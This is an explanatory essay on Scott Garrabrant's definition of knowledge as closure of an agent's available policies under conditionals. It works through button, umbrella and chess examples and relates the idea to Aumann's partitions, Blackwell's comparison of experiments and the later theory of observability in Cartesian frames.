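# Scott Garrabrant's "Knowledge is Freedom": defining knowledge by the actions it makes available

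## The proposal: to know a fact is to be free to act on it

Scott Garrabrant's *Knowledge is Freedom* defines knowledge by what an agent can do. On this definition, an agent knows whether the sky is blue if, for any two of its plans, it can follow one when the sky is blue and the other when it is not. The essay belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and to agent foundations, a small field whose researchers look for mathematical descriptions of agents that are part of the world they reason about and act in. Garrabrant posted the short essay on 9 February 2018 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of that field's work has appeared.

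Garrabrant wrote the essay in early 2018, as one of several short posts, while he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He has a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA, in combinatorics, according to a podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). In April 2018, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran a prize for work on AI alignment, gave him $4,000 for a batch of the posts, calling each "a small but noticeable step forward". Their announcement links to this essay. He stayed at MIRI until mid-2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to continue as independent researchers.

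LessWrong authors often open with an "epistemic status", a line telling readers how much confidence to place in the post. Garrabrant's was "Type Error", the error reported when code supplies one kind of object where another kind belongs. He did not explain the joke, but it fits because he defined knowledge as a property of a set of plans, while people usually take it to be a relation between a mind and a truth.

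### Policies, facts and closure

In the model, an agent faces an environment, which is one complete way its surroundings could be. E is the set of all environments and A is the set of actions. A policy is a function from E to A, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every environment. With two possible actions, there are four policies for two environments and 1,024 for ten.

An agent can usually carry out only some of these policies. Garrabrant called the set of policies the agent could implement P, and he left "could" undefined, admitting that the word confused him too. The model describes the agent only by its list of actions and P, with no separate component for its memory, senses or opinions.

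In the essay, a "fact" is closer to a question, together with its answer in each environment, than to a truth, which is the word's ordinary meaning. Formally, it consists of a set F of possible answers and a function φ: E→F that takes each environment to its answer. For the sky, F contains "true" and "false", and φ sends environments with a blue sky to "true" and all others to "false". The function groups the environments by answer. The most detailed fact puts every environment in its own group, so its answer fully specifies the environment. The least detailed has the same answer everywhere, so it puts all environments in one group. Because facts are questions, the definition concerns knowing *whether* the sky is blue and does not treat "knowing that it is" as a separate state.

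A conditional policy joins several policies together along the lines of a fact. Suppose the agent picks one available policy for each possible answer. That choice is a function c: F→P. The conditional policy built from it sends each environment e to the action

c(φ(e))(e).

The formula reads from the inside out. φ(e) is the answer for environment e, c assigns a policy to that answer, and that policy is then applied to e. Garrabrant compared the result to an "if" statement in a program. The formula uses e twice, once to choose the policy and once to apply it, because the policies being joined may themselves depend on the environment.

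Under Garrabrant's definition, the agent knows the fact when, for every choice c: F→P, the conditional policy built from c is also in P. A set is closed under an operation when applying the operation to its members never leads outside the set, so the condition is that P is closed under conditionals on that fact. An agent that can respond to the sky in one way may still not know the fact, because the definition requires every response it could assemble from its other abilities.

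### The sky and the two buttons

Garrabrant illustrated conditional policies with an agent that can push a red button or a green one. His example becomes small enough to check by hand if there are just two environments, one with a blue sky and one with a grey sky. Four policies exist:

| Policy | Blue sky | Grey sky |
|---|---|---|
| Always red | red | red |
| Always green | green | green |
| Red-on-blue | red | green |
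| Green-on-blue | green | red |

Suppose an agent has only the two constant policies, always red and always green. With two policies and two answers, there are four ways to choose c. Assigning always red to both answers yields always red, and likewise for always green. But assigning always red to "blue" and always green to "grey" yields red-on-blue, which the agent does not have. The agent can push either button, but it cannot make its choice depend on the sky, so it does not know whether the sky is blue. This matches the common-sense judgment about someone pushing buttons in a windowless room.

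If the agent has all four policies, it passes. There are now sixteen ways to choose c, but we don't need to check them, because any conditional policy is a function from the two environments to the two buttons, and P already contains every such function.

An agent with only three of the four policies fails. If it has always red, always green and red-on-blue, then assigning always green to "blue" and always red to "grey" produces green-on-blue, the one policy it lacks. This agent is harder to picture because it can respond to the sky in one direction but not the other, which looks more like a prohibition than ignorance. Garrabrant himself remarked that an agent barred from a single specific policy is hard to imagine as being in any state of knowledge, but his definition still counts it as not knowing.

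An agent with only one policy, say "always red", meets the definition trivially. The only possible c assigns "always red" to both answers, so following c amounts to "always red", which is the policy the agent has. The definition therefore implies that this agent knows every fact. Garrabrant called this consequence weird, and a reader of the post proposed a repair.

Oddly, a new option can take knowledge away, as Garrabrant noted in discussing a more complicated case. An agent with only always red knows the colour of the sky. It stops knowing when it gains always green, still does not know when it gains red-on-blue, and knows again when it gains green-on-blue. The effect does not depend on the degenerate agent at the start of this sequence. An agent with always red and red-on-blue has to push red under a blue sky and may push either button under a grey one. It knows the colour of the sky,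 because every conditional policy it can build is one of the two it already has. If it gains always green, it no longer knows, because green-on-blue is now a policy it can build but is not one of its options.

Closure requires that the agent's choice of action under a blue sky not restrict its choice under a grey one. Suppose we list the actions available to the agent under each colour. The agent knows the colour of the sky exactly when it can combine any action on one list with any action on the other. If P is closed, each action belongs to some policy in P, so we can let c assign the relevant policy to each colour, and the resulting conditional policy is also in P. Conversely, if every combination is available, P is closed, because every conditional policy is such a combination. So if the agent knows the fact, the number of policies in P equals the product of the lengths of the lists. With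 two buttons, each list has one or two actions, so P must have one, two or four members and cannot have three.

An agent can have the right number of policies and still fail the test. Suppose it has exactly two, red-on-blue and green-on-blue. Both track the sky perfectly, but joining them can give always red, which the agent does not have. A person in a windowless room with a lever could be in this position. Outside, a machine with a light sensor pushes the buttons, and the lever only sets whether it pushes red or green when the sky is blue. The person has these two policies but no idea what the sky looks like, because the sensor's information reaches the buttons without being available to the person. The definition seems to get this case right. Under a cruder rule, that an agent knows a fact if its behaviour depends on it, the person would wrongly count as knowing the colour of the sky.

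### Knowledge without belief

The traditional analysis in philosophy takes knowledge to be a true belief that the believer has good reason to hold. Garrabrant's definition uses none of these conditions. The agent need not represent the sky, assign a probability to its being blue, or have looked out of the window. It also need not ever use the fact. An agent that always pushes red, but could have acted in any of the other three ways, knows the colour of the sky just as well as one that responds to it every time.

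The definition leaves out belief but still depends on how an agent is connected to the world. In a standard philosophical example, someone glances at a clock that stopped yesterday at noon, and by luck it is now noon. Their belief is true and they have an ordinary reason for it, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Garrabrant's condition explains the hesitation without mentioning reasons. The person cannot carry out the plan "leave if it is noon, otherwise stay", because at one o'clock the clock would still show noon and they would still leave. A policy covers every environment, including those that did not come about, so a lucky guess in the actual one does not help.

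Garrabrant wrote that he did not yet know how to connect the definition to probability and proof, which he listed among the other basic notions of epistemics, the part of a theory of agents that deals with belief and knowledge. He also found it annoying that the definition tied knowledge to something as confusing as free will. But he suspected that this tie was necessary, and that researchers had struggled to describe how an agent models a world containing itself because they had tried to do so without decision theory.

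### Partitions and signals

Economists had linked information with available plans long before 2018, though Garrabrant's post mentioned none of that work. Garrabrant defines knowledge by the actions it makes available, whereas economists usually take a player's information as given and use it to restrict the player's actions. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, began with a finite set of states of the world and gave each player an information partition, which divides the states into cells. The player knows which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is the true one. Aumann called this the standard model for situations where people have different information. He then required each player to take the same action in every state within a cell, because the player cannot tell those states apart.

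Although Garrabrant starts from behaviour, one can recover a partition from his P, at least when the number of environments is finite. An agent that knows a fact also knows any coarser version of it, since it can assign the same policy to all the answers that the coarser question lumps together. An agent that knows two facts also knows their combination. For each answer to the first question, it can build a policy that branches on the second, and closure puts these policies in P. It can then branch among them on the first question, and closure puts the resulting policy in P too. For example, suppose the environments also vary in temperature, warm or cold, so that there are four environments and sixteen policies. An agent that knows both the sky and the temperature, and can push either button regardless, has all sixteen. Because known facts can be combined in this way, every agent has one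 most detailed fact that it knows, and everything else it knows is a coarsening of that fact. The groups into which this fact divides the environments are the agent's information partition.

The two approaches agree in the ordinary case. Suppose there are at least two actions, and P contains exactly the policies that are constant on each cell of a given partition. Then that partition is the most detailed fact the agent knows. Branching on its cells gives another policy that is constant on each cell, whereas branching on anything finer would sometimes split a cell, which P does not permit. The approaches differ when P has some other form. Under Aumann's rule, red-on-blue and green-on-blue both require a player whose partition separates blue from grey. For Garrabrant, an agent with only those two policies does not know the colour of the sky. An economist could reply that the modeller has misdescribed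 the agent in the windowless room, whose action is setting a lever, not pushing a button. This reply is fair, but it depends on first deciding where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

Aumann's model also includes what he called the "modest assumption" that each player knows which action he chooses. Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent that is part of its own environment does not know which action it chooses.

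A more similar idea comes from statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, followed earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman in comparing experiments, or sources of evidence, by what they allow a statistician to achieve. Each rule for acting on an experiment's outcome has an expected loss in each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, it makes attainable every combination of losses that the other does. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, calls this a "somewhat agnostic approach" because it considers all the attainable results, not which of them the decision maker would choose.

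The button example shows how the sets grow. Suppose red is the right button under a blue sky and green under a grey one, and pressing the wrong button gives a loss of 1. Each pair below lists the expected loss under blue, then under grey. An agent that can't see the sky gets (0, 1) by always pressing red, (1, 0) by always pressing green, and the points on the line between them by choosing at random. A signal that is right 80% of the time in either state adds (0.2, 0.2) if the agent follows it and (0.8, 0.8) if the agent does the opposite, which widens the line into a four-sided region. A perfect view of the sky adds (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the region becomes the full square.

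Blackwell's theorem connects this growth to the signals themselves. One finite experiment is more informative than another exactly when random noise, applied in the same way in every state, can turn its outcomes into the other's. For example, the 80% signal is a perfect view of the sky with the report randomly flipped one time in five. In 1951 Blackwell proved that an experiment that can be turned into another this way is always the more informative of the two, but he proved the converse only for two states. Börgers gives a proof for any finite number of states.

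Blackwell and Garrabrant both describe information by the policies it makes possible, but Garrabrant's test depends on the structure of the set of policies rather than its size. Every set in Blackwell's comparison comes from some signal, and a better signal never removes a policy. Garrabrant allowed P to be any set of policies, including sets that no signal would produce, so his agent with three policies can know less than his agent with one. Blackwell also let the available actions vary without limit, so a lack of actions could never be mistaken for a lack of information. Garrabrant's P reflects both limits together.

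## Limits of the definition: one's own action and partial knowledge

In the button examples, the agent's behaviour was not part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) pointed out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action also separate the agent from its environment, so the agent can model its surroundings in every detail and never has to reason about itself. In *Knowledge is Freedom*, Garrabrant dropped this separation and asked whether an agent inside its environment can know what it will do. By his definition, an agent that is free to choose between two actions cannot know which one it will take.

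### Why an agent with a choice does not know its own action

If the agent is part of the environment, a complete description of the environment includes what the agent does. The agent's action is then a fact like any other, given by a function that maps each environment to the action the agent takes there. Suppose the agent has at least two actions, a and b, and that P contains both "always a" and "always b". If the agent knew its own action, P would be closed under conditionals on that fact. Let c assign "always b" to the answer a, and "always a" to every other answer. The resulting conditional policy is to do b in environments where the agent does a, and a in all others.

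The agent cannot follow this policy in any environment, because the policy requires b if the agent does a, and requires a if it does anything else. Garrabrant assumed that an agent's options never include a contradictory policy, so this one is not in P. Therefore P is not closed, and the agent does not know its action.

With two buttons, the smallest version has two environments, one in which the agent pushes red and one in which it pushes green:

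| Policy | Where it pushes red | Where it pushes green | Environments that fit the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | red | red | the first |
| Always green | green | green | the second |
| Same | red | green | both |
| Opposite | green | red | neither |

The agent can have at most the first three policies, and that set is not closed. Such a set seemed artificial in the sky example, but here the fourth policy is missing for a logical reason. Garrabrant suspected that sets like this might be necessary for discussing self-reference.

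The argument depends heavily on the assumption about contradictory policies. As a function from environments to actions, "opposite" is as well formed as the other three. "Always red" also conflicts with the environment in which the agent pushes green. So the assumption has to allow a policy that fits some environment and exclude one that fits none.

The assumption is easier to accept in an ordinary case, such as a forecaster announcing which button someone will push. The forecaster can be reliably right only if that person can't respond by pushing the other button.

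On Garrabrant's reading, an agent that could take several actions does not know which one it will take. He thought this might also help explain "could", since having several options may be connected with uncertainty about which one will happen. An agent with a single policy trivially knows every fact, including its own action. He told a reader that the definition brought him closer to seeing why an agent that knows its action has already decided.

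This reading goes slightly further than the proof, which assumes the agent has both constant policies. An agent with only "always red" and "same" has two options but passes the test, because any way of combining them gives one of the two. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) includes a more general theorem that an agent cannot observe what it controls.

Some philosophers had reached a similar conclusion by another route. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argued that people choosing among options should regard each one as a serious possibility, so they cannot be certain which they will choose. He also made the stronger claim that they should not assign probabilities to their options at all. In his argument, someone prefers a to b, and a bookmaker offers them a bet that pays a fixed sum if they choose a. They can accept the bet and then choose a, so any price up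 to the full sum is acceptable. If betting odds measure belief, the person is already certain of choosing a, so b is no longer a serious possibility and there is nothing left to decide.

Critics have questioned the link between bets and beliefs. *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) objects that Levi's case relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects many of the main arguments for the thesis, including those from betting. These objections don't apply to Garrabrant's result, because it doesn't involve bets or degrees of belief. For the same reason, it doesn't support Levi's stronger view. Someone who orders coffee every morning can be 99% sure of ordering it today without contradicting Garrabrant. His result implies only that they can't follow the policy of ordering tea if and only if they are going to order coffee.

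### Counting what a partly informed agent can do

Garrabrant took the result as a reason to "aim lower" and consider partial knowledge. In his example, a fact has four possible values, 1 to 4, and an agent has four actions, ac, ad, bc and bd. The two letters can stand for two successive choices, first a or b, then c or d. The agent always has the four constant policies, and each kind of partial knowledge corresponds to a different set P.

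Garrabrant described these sets without counting them. If there is one environment for each number, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible policies.

| What the agent can find out | Calculation | Available policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | one action for all numbers | 4 |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| The number, but only if its first choice is a | 16 + 2 | 18 |
| Whether it is odd or whether it exceeds 2, but not both | 16 + 16 − 4 | 28 |
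| The number, after its first choice | 2 × 16 | 32 |
| The number, before it acts | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 256 |

The agent with 16 policies knows a coarser fact. It picks one action for 1 and 3 and, independently, one action for 2 and 4.

The agent with 32 policies learns the number between its two choices. It has two options for the first letter, and then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to assign c or d to the four numbers. It cannot follow "always ac" for some numbers and "always bc" for others, because its first choice would then depend on a number it has not yet learned. But it can combine any policies in this way if they agree on the first choice. Garrabrant found this case particularly interesting because it describes an agent moving through time as a single timeless agent with partial knowledge of what it will learn. *Time in Cartesian Frames* later developed the idea formally.

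The agent with 18 policies learns the number only if its first choice is a, and it then has the same 16 ways to continue. If it chooses b, it doesn't learn the number and must pick the same option, c or d, for every number. It can therefore join policies freely as long as they all begin with a.

The agent with 28 policies has limited time to think. Before it acts, it can work out whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. Sixteen policies depend at most on the answer to the first question, and sixteen at most on the answer to the second. The four constant policies are in both groups, so the total is 28.

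This agent has every policy of the agent that knows only parity (whether the number is odd or even), and twelve more. Yet it does not know the parity, so the extra options have taken knowledge away, as in the example of the sky. Two of its policies are "always ac" and "ac for 1 and 2, bd for 3 and 4". To know the parity, it would have to be able to follow the second when the number is odd and the first when it is even, which means doing bd for 3 and ac for everything else. That policy is not available, because picking out the number 3 requires knowing both parity and size. The agent that knows only parity does not have this problem, because none of its policies depends on size.

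Under the definition, the agent with 28 policies does not know the parity, which sounds odd because it can work out the parity whenever it chooses to. To know the parity, it would have to be able to use it on top of anything else it can do. By this standard, the agents with 18, 28 and 32 policies all know nothing about the number, just like the agent with only the four constant policies. These agents have quite different sets P, so P describes their partial knowledge much better than the yes-or-no test does.

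### Gaps, errors and smooth responses

Suppose an agent can read the number in clear air but not in fog. Each of the four numbers can occur in either, which makes eight environments. The agent then knows a different fact, with five answers: 1, 2, 3, 4 and "undetermined". It can pick one of four actions for each answer, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. It still doesn't know the number, because in fog it cannot carry out "ac for 1, otherwise bd". An agent that always reads the number but cannot tell fog from clear air does know the number, although it has only 4⁴ = 256 policies.

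Another agent might rely on an instrument that is occasionally wrong. The agent knows the reading, and by acting on it can usually do what suits the true number. But a single environment with a wrong reading can be enough to stop the agent from knowing the number itself. Blackwell's theory includes probabilities and losses, so it could be used to compare such an instrument with a perfect one. Garrabrant's model has neither, so it can represent a good proxy as wrong in few environments, but not how likely those environments are.

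Garrabrant also suggested limiting P to continuous or computable functions of the environment. For example, suppose an agent sets a dial between 0 and 1 in response to the temperature and can follow any continuous policy, meaning one in which the setting never jumps. This agent does not know whether the temperature is above 20 degrees. If it did, it could combine "dial at 0" and "dial at 1" into a policy that jumps at 20. The same reasoning applies to every question about the temperature that has more than one possible answer. The agent therefore knows nothing about the temperature under this definition, even though its dial can track the temperature very closely.

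Computable policies, which a program could carry out, are less restrictive. If the agent has all of them, it knows the answer to any question that has finitely many possible answers and that a program can settle from a description of the environment. It does not know, for example, whether an arbitrary program described in the environment will ever stop running, because no program can settle that in every case.

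### Promises, and knowing what one knows

Garrabrant noticed that a precommitment, a decision made in advance that removes some of one's later options, can destroy knowledge. Suppose an agent that sees the sky has all four button policies, then promises never to follow green-on-blue. Only three policies remain, so by this definition the agent no longer knows the colour of the sky, although its eyesight has not changed.

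Garrabrant added that normal precommitments, of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", do not have this effect. An agent that promises to push red whenever the sky is blue still has two policies available, always red and red-on-blue. Any combination of these two policies also keeps the promise, so the set of available policies stays closed. The harmful promise leaves both buttons available under each colour but forbids one combination. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) later defined committing as restricting oneself to some subset of one's options, which covers both kinds of promise.

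The other difficulty concerns an agent's knowledge of its own knowledge. What an agent knows depends on its set P, so for the agent to know what it knows, P would have to be a fact about the environment, with a value in each environment. But there are more possible sets than environments. With two environments and two actions, there are four policies and therefore 16 possible sets P, including the empty one. Across two environments, P can take at most two of these values. Adding environments makes the problem worse, since three environments allow eight policies and 256 sets.

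Recording less detail helps only a little. We could record just the most detailed fact the agent knows, which is a way of sorting the environments into groups. With two environments, there are as many ways to sort them as there are environments, but three can be sorted in five ways and four in fifteen.

As a remedy, Garrabrant proposed allowing only some policies, or only some states of knowledge, from the beginning. For example, if the agent in the fog can only be informed or uninformed about the number, and the weather determines which, then it knows whether it is informed.

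Garrabrant had already looked for a restriction on policies in March 2017, when he posed an open problem about agents that observe one another. Each agent sees one other agent and responds with a probability of taking one of two actions. He wanted a collection of agents rich enough that every continuous policy belongs to some agent, with similar agents having similar policies. If all functions counted as policies, the same kind of argument that rules out "opposite" would make this impossible. That argument needs a change that alters every response, such as swapping red and green. But a continuous change to a probability always leaves at least one value unchanged. For instance, replacing p with 1 − p leaves one half unchanged.

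The continuous version still seems to fail. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gave a proof that no such collection can have a single notion of closeness between agents and a suitable matching notion for policies. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes the result more cautiously, as an obstruction to a direct construction. McCallum did construct a collection that uses two notions of closeness, a finer one for agents as they choose and a coarser one for agents as others see them.

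A computable version of the problem has a positive answer. The solution uses programs that can toss coins and consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about how likely such programs are to produce a given output. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents the contradiction. A single numbered list of these programs then covers every policy that such a program can carry out when given a number from the list.

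## How the idea returned as observability in Cartesian frames

In October 2020 Garrabrant began publishing a theory of agents called Cartesian frames, which includes a test for what an agent can observe. The test is the closure condition from *Knowledge is Freedom*, except that the fact in question may now depend on what the agent does. With this change, the limit on self-knowledge becomes a theorem.

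### Frames, control and observation

A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the environment's options, with each cell holding the resulting world. Formally, a frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of rows, E is the set of columns, and · is a function that takes an option a and an environment e to a world a·e. In the 2018 essay, A was the set of actions, but here it is closer to P, the set of available policies, because a single option can be a plan for a whole year.

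Garrabrant and colleagues call the frames "Cartesian" because each one formally separates an agent from its environment. The same worlds can have many frames. For example, the agent can be a sports team, with its opponents in the environment, or a single player, with the player's teammates also in the environment.

A property of the world is a set S of worlds, such as those where it rains. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S. An agent that can do both controls S.

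The agent can observe S if, for any two options a0 and a1, it also has an option that amounts to "a0 if S holds, otherwise a1". Garrabrant, in slides for a talk that October, wrote if(S, a0, a1) for the set of options that fit this description. An option a belongs to the set when two conditions hold for every environment e:

- If a·e is in S, then a·e = a0·e.
- If a·e is not in S, then a·e = a1·e.

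S is observable when the set if(S, a0, a1) is nonempty for every a0 and a1. The conditions for an option a to belong to this set depend on the world that a itself produces.

The main example in the slides is an agent that may carry an umbrella:

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | none in rain | none in sun |
| Umbrella only if it rains | umbrella in rain | none in sun |
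| Umbrella only if it is sunny | none in rain | umbrella in sun |

An agent that cannot see the weather has only the first two rows. To observe rain, it would need an option that matches "umbrella" when it rains and "no umbrella" when it doesn't. That option is the third row, which this agent lacks, so it cannot observe rain. An agent that sees the weather has all four rows. For any two of them, the table also contains the row that matches the first in rain and the second in sun, so rain is observable for this agent.

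Seeing the weather also gives the agent more control. With two rows, it controls only whether it carries an umbrella. With four, it also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather, because the third row guarantees a match and the fourth a mismatch.

Control is a strict condition. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, so that all four rows lead to the same world. The agent no longer controls anything, since every row now contains a world with no agent and no umbrella. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. It can also observe the meteor, in the technical sense, because all its options have the same result in that column.

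### Why no agent observes what it controls

If S is observable, every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment's option alone determines whether S holds. This condition is simpler to test, so we can check it before checking every pair of options.

To prove this, suppose that some column e contains worlds both inside and outside S. Let a0 be an option for which a0·e is outside S, and a1 an option for which a1·e is inside S. If S were observable, the agent would have an option a in if(S, a0, a1). If a·e is in S, then it equals a0·e, which is outside S. If a·e is not in S, then it equals a1·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so S is not observable.

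If the agent controls S, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Every column then contains a world in S and a world outside it, so S is not observable. The proof works only if there is at least one column, which is why the theorem requires a nonempty environment.

The lemma is stronger than the theorem, because even partial influence rules out observation. For example, the agent can prevent being out in the rain without an umbrella by always carrying one, but it can't ensure that outcome, because the sun may shine. The agent therefore doesn't control this property. It can't observe the property either, because the rain column contains one world where the agent gets wet and another where it stays dry. With all four rows, the agent controls four of the sixteen possible sets of worlds, observes another four (including the empty set and the set of all worlds), and neither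 controls nor observes the remaining eight.

A property can pass the column test without being observable. In the table with two rows, every outcome in the rain column belongs to "it rains", and no outcome in the sun column does. The environment alone determines the weather, but this agent cannot observe the weather because it lacks the conditional options.

### What changed between 2018 and 2020

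The closure condition is the same in both versions, and we can turn any agent from the 2018 model into a frame. Each available policy becomes a row, each environment becomes a column, and each cell contains the environment and the action the policy assigns to it. In this frame, the agent can observe the answer to a yes-or-no question about the environment exactly when it knows the answer by the 2018 definition. The umbrella table is the earlier table of buttons and skies with new labels.

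The oddities of closure therefore carry over. An agent with only one option, such as a powerless bystander, observes everything, and an agent can lose an observable by gaining an option (a new row in the frame's matrix).

The versions differ in what counts as a fact. In the 2018 version, a fact depended only on the environment, so Garrabrant could consider self-knowledge only by placing the agent inside its environment and assuming there were no contradictory policies. In the 2020 version, a fact is a property of worlds that the agent helps produce, so the agent's own action is treated like any other property.

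A frame with a single column shows the difference. Suppose one row leads to a world where the agent pushes red, and the other to a world where it pushes green. To observe its own action, the agent would need a row for the "opposite" policy, which pushes green if the agent pushes red and red if it pushes green. That row's one cell must hold exactly one world, but neither world is consistent with the policy, so the frame cannot contain the row. The definition of a frame in effect includes a milder version of the old assumption, requiring only that the agent's option and the environment's option together determine what happens.

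Cartesian frames do not make the word "could" any clearer. As Rohin Shah noted in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), a frame takes choice as fundamental, so the theory does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. It describes how a situation looks to something we already regard as able to choose.

Shah, who then worked at the AI company DeepMind, also drew the connection to *Knowledge is Freedom*, writing in a comment on 29 November 2020 and again in the newsletter on 2 December that the "overall story is similar". He added that he had liked the idea before but had seen little discussion of it.

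Garrabrant does not seem to have connected the two ideas in print. The pages listed as linking to *Knowledge is Freedom* include Shah's comment and newsletter, but none of Garrabrant's posts on Cartesian frames. The "conceptual parents" Garrabrant named in the October slides were Marcus Hutter's model of an agent exchanging actions and observations with its environment, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. Judging by the condition they share, one idea probably grew out of the other.

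### Splitting an agent and putting it back together

Garrabrant later gave several other definitions of observability and proved them equivalent, except in some degenerate cases. Each involves splitting the agent according to the property, recombining the parts so that every conditional option is available, and checking whether the result is the same as the original agent, ignoring duplicate rows and columns.

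*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) gives one version of observability. We first assume that it will rain, which deletes the sun column and leaves an agent with two distinct options, umbrella or no umbrella. Assuming sun gives a second agent with two options. We then combine them into an agent that picks one option for rain and one for sun, while the environment picks the weather. This agent has 2 × 2 = 4 options, which are the four rows of the umbrella table. Rain is observable if the original agent had all four rows, because combining the two agents then recovers it. If the original agent had only two rows, the combined agent is more capable, so rain is not observable.

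A second method also splits the agent into a rain half and a sun half, but recombines them as a team. Both members exist in both kinds of weather, but the first decides about the umbrella only if it rains, and the second only if it is sunny. Together they again have four options.

The remaining method moves the weather across the boundary between agent and environment. "Internalizing" the weather lets the agent choose it, so the agent can pick any of the four worlds directly. "Externalizing" the weather then gives that choice back to the environment, and the agent has to specify what it would do in each kind of weather. This again produces the table with four rows, which matches the agent's original table if the agent started with four rows but not if it started with two.

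Shah's intuition for why these methods agree is that the environment must have all the control over an observable property. If the agent had some control, decomposition would lose information that recombination could not restore. Shah noted that this wording was his own and that Garrabrant might not accept it.

The two methods of splitting correspond to two views of what happens when an agent learns something, which Garrabrant called "updateful" and "updateless". On the updateful view, an agent that sees rain treats the sunny worlds as if they did not exist, just as the half that received a promise of rain does. On the updateless view, the sunny worlds still matter, but the agent now makes only the part of its decision that has no effect on them.

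The views are equivalent when the agent truly observes the weather, but they differ when it only approximately observes it. Garrabrant preferred the updateless view because it makes sense to say that part of an agent has a *small* effect on worlds where it doesn't make the observation. The updateful view can't describe a small effect on those worlds because it has already deleted them.

Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, shows why effects on other worlds matter. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a small payment. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a large reward, but only if it would have paid on tails. The agent has two options:

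| Option | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | loses a little | gains a lot |
| Refuse if asked | loses nothing | gains nothing |

The coin alone determines each column, as the lemma requires. But to observe the coin, the agent would need an option to refuse on tails and still earn the reward on heads, and the predictor makes this impossible. So even an agent looking straight at the coin doesn't observe it in Garrabrant's sense. The table has the same structure as the umbrella table with two rows.

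Garrabrant reached the same conclusion in 2021 using finite factored sets, the theory he developed next. In that theory, an agent observes an event only if its choice cannot affect whether the event happens and cannot affect anything the agent cares about when the event doesn't happen. Counterfactual mugging violates the second requirement. In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which violates the first, the agent can see what is in a box but also influences the contents, because a predictor filled the box according to what it expected the agent to do.

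### The same agent described in more detail

What an agent can observe also depends on how finely we describe the world. Garrabrant's example is an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The AI can give a fixed answer without thinking, which keeps it cool, or work out the answer, which heats it up. It can observe whether the number is prime if the description covers only the number and the answer, but not if the description also includes the AI's temperature. The AI can stay cool while always answering "prime" or always answering "not prime", but it can't stay cool while giving the first answer for primes and the second for other numbers, because it would have to work out which answer to give.

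The same problem affects the umbrella example. Someone who looks outside and takes an umbrella differs, at least in memory, from someone who takes one without looking. If the worlds include this difference, no option combines the two plans that don't involve looking, and rain is no longer observable. In a sufficiently detailed description of a physical agent, almost nothing may be observable, because checking a fact leaves traces. This is a drawback of the definition, but it also explains why we usually describe agents by their behaviour and leave out their inner workings.

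If a property makes sense in both the detailed and the coarser description, leaving out detail can make it observable but never unobservable. Control does not change, because whether a row lies inside S doesn't depend on how finely we divide the worlds within S.

In 2021, Garrabrant and colleagues presented the theory to philosophers in a paper with levels of description as a main theme. They connect this theme to Leonard Savage's problem of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified model of an agent's situation would still be best in a more detailed one. Decision theorists usually study which act to choose, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues study which acts an agent has, how these change with the description, and how the acts of several agents combine. The paper presents only part of the theory, and its main text does not cover observables. It also leaves probability over environments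 for future work, so it does not fill the gap that Garrabrant noted in 2018.

Garrabrant also mentioned a less strict test as a possible extension, but kept to the simpler one. Under the less strict test, an agent can *distinguish* S from T, two properties that never hold together, if it can copy one option whenever S holds and another whenever T holds. When neither holds, it may copy either option. For example, someone whose thermometer can be off by a degree cannot observe whether the temperature is above 20, but can distinguish temperatures below 18 from those above 22.

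### Learning over time

A frame doesn't represent time explicitly, but the theorem suggests an order. If an agent can't observe what it controls, then what it observes must in some sense come before what it controls. To describe learning, we can treat each option as a plan for a whole sequence of moves and each world as a complete history.

Shah illustrated this with a game of chess in which Alice plays white and Bob plays black. Alice has seen Bob's first move when she chooses her second, but his move is not observable in the frame for the whole game because her first move cannot depend on it. The same result follows from the lemma, since Bob's option is a strategy that may specify different replies to different openings, so it doesn't settle his first move on its own.

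The remedy is to externalize Alice's first move, treating it as part of the environment. The agent in the new frame is Alice from her second move onwards, and she can observe Bob's first move. Externalizing her second move as well gives the frame for her third, and so on. Across this sequence of frames, Alice never gains control or loses an observable. By her third move, she no longer controls her first two moves but can observe Bob's first two.

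The same operation works on the agent with 32 policies, which learns a number between its two choices. If we externalize its first choice, the environment supplies both the first letter and the number, which makes eight combinations. The agent picks c or d for each, so it has 2⁸ = 256 options and can observe the number. It has more options despite losing control of the first letter, because it now needs a plan for each letter it might be given.

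In 2021, Garrabrant wrote that Cartesian frames had mostly failed to capture a meaningful notion of time, and that finite factored sets did better. He said on the AXRP podcast that year that he hoped to carry much of the theory of Cartesian frames over to finite factored sets.

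## What readers disputed and what they used

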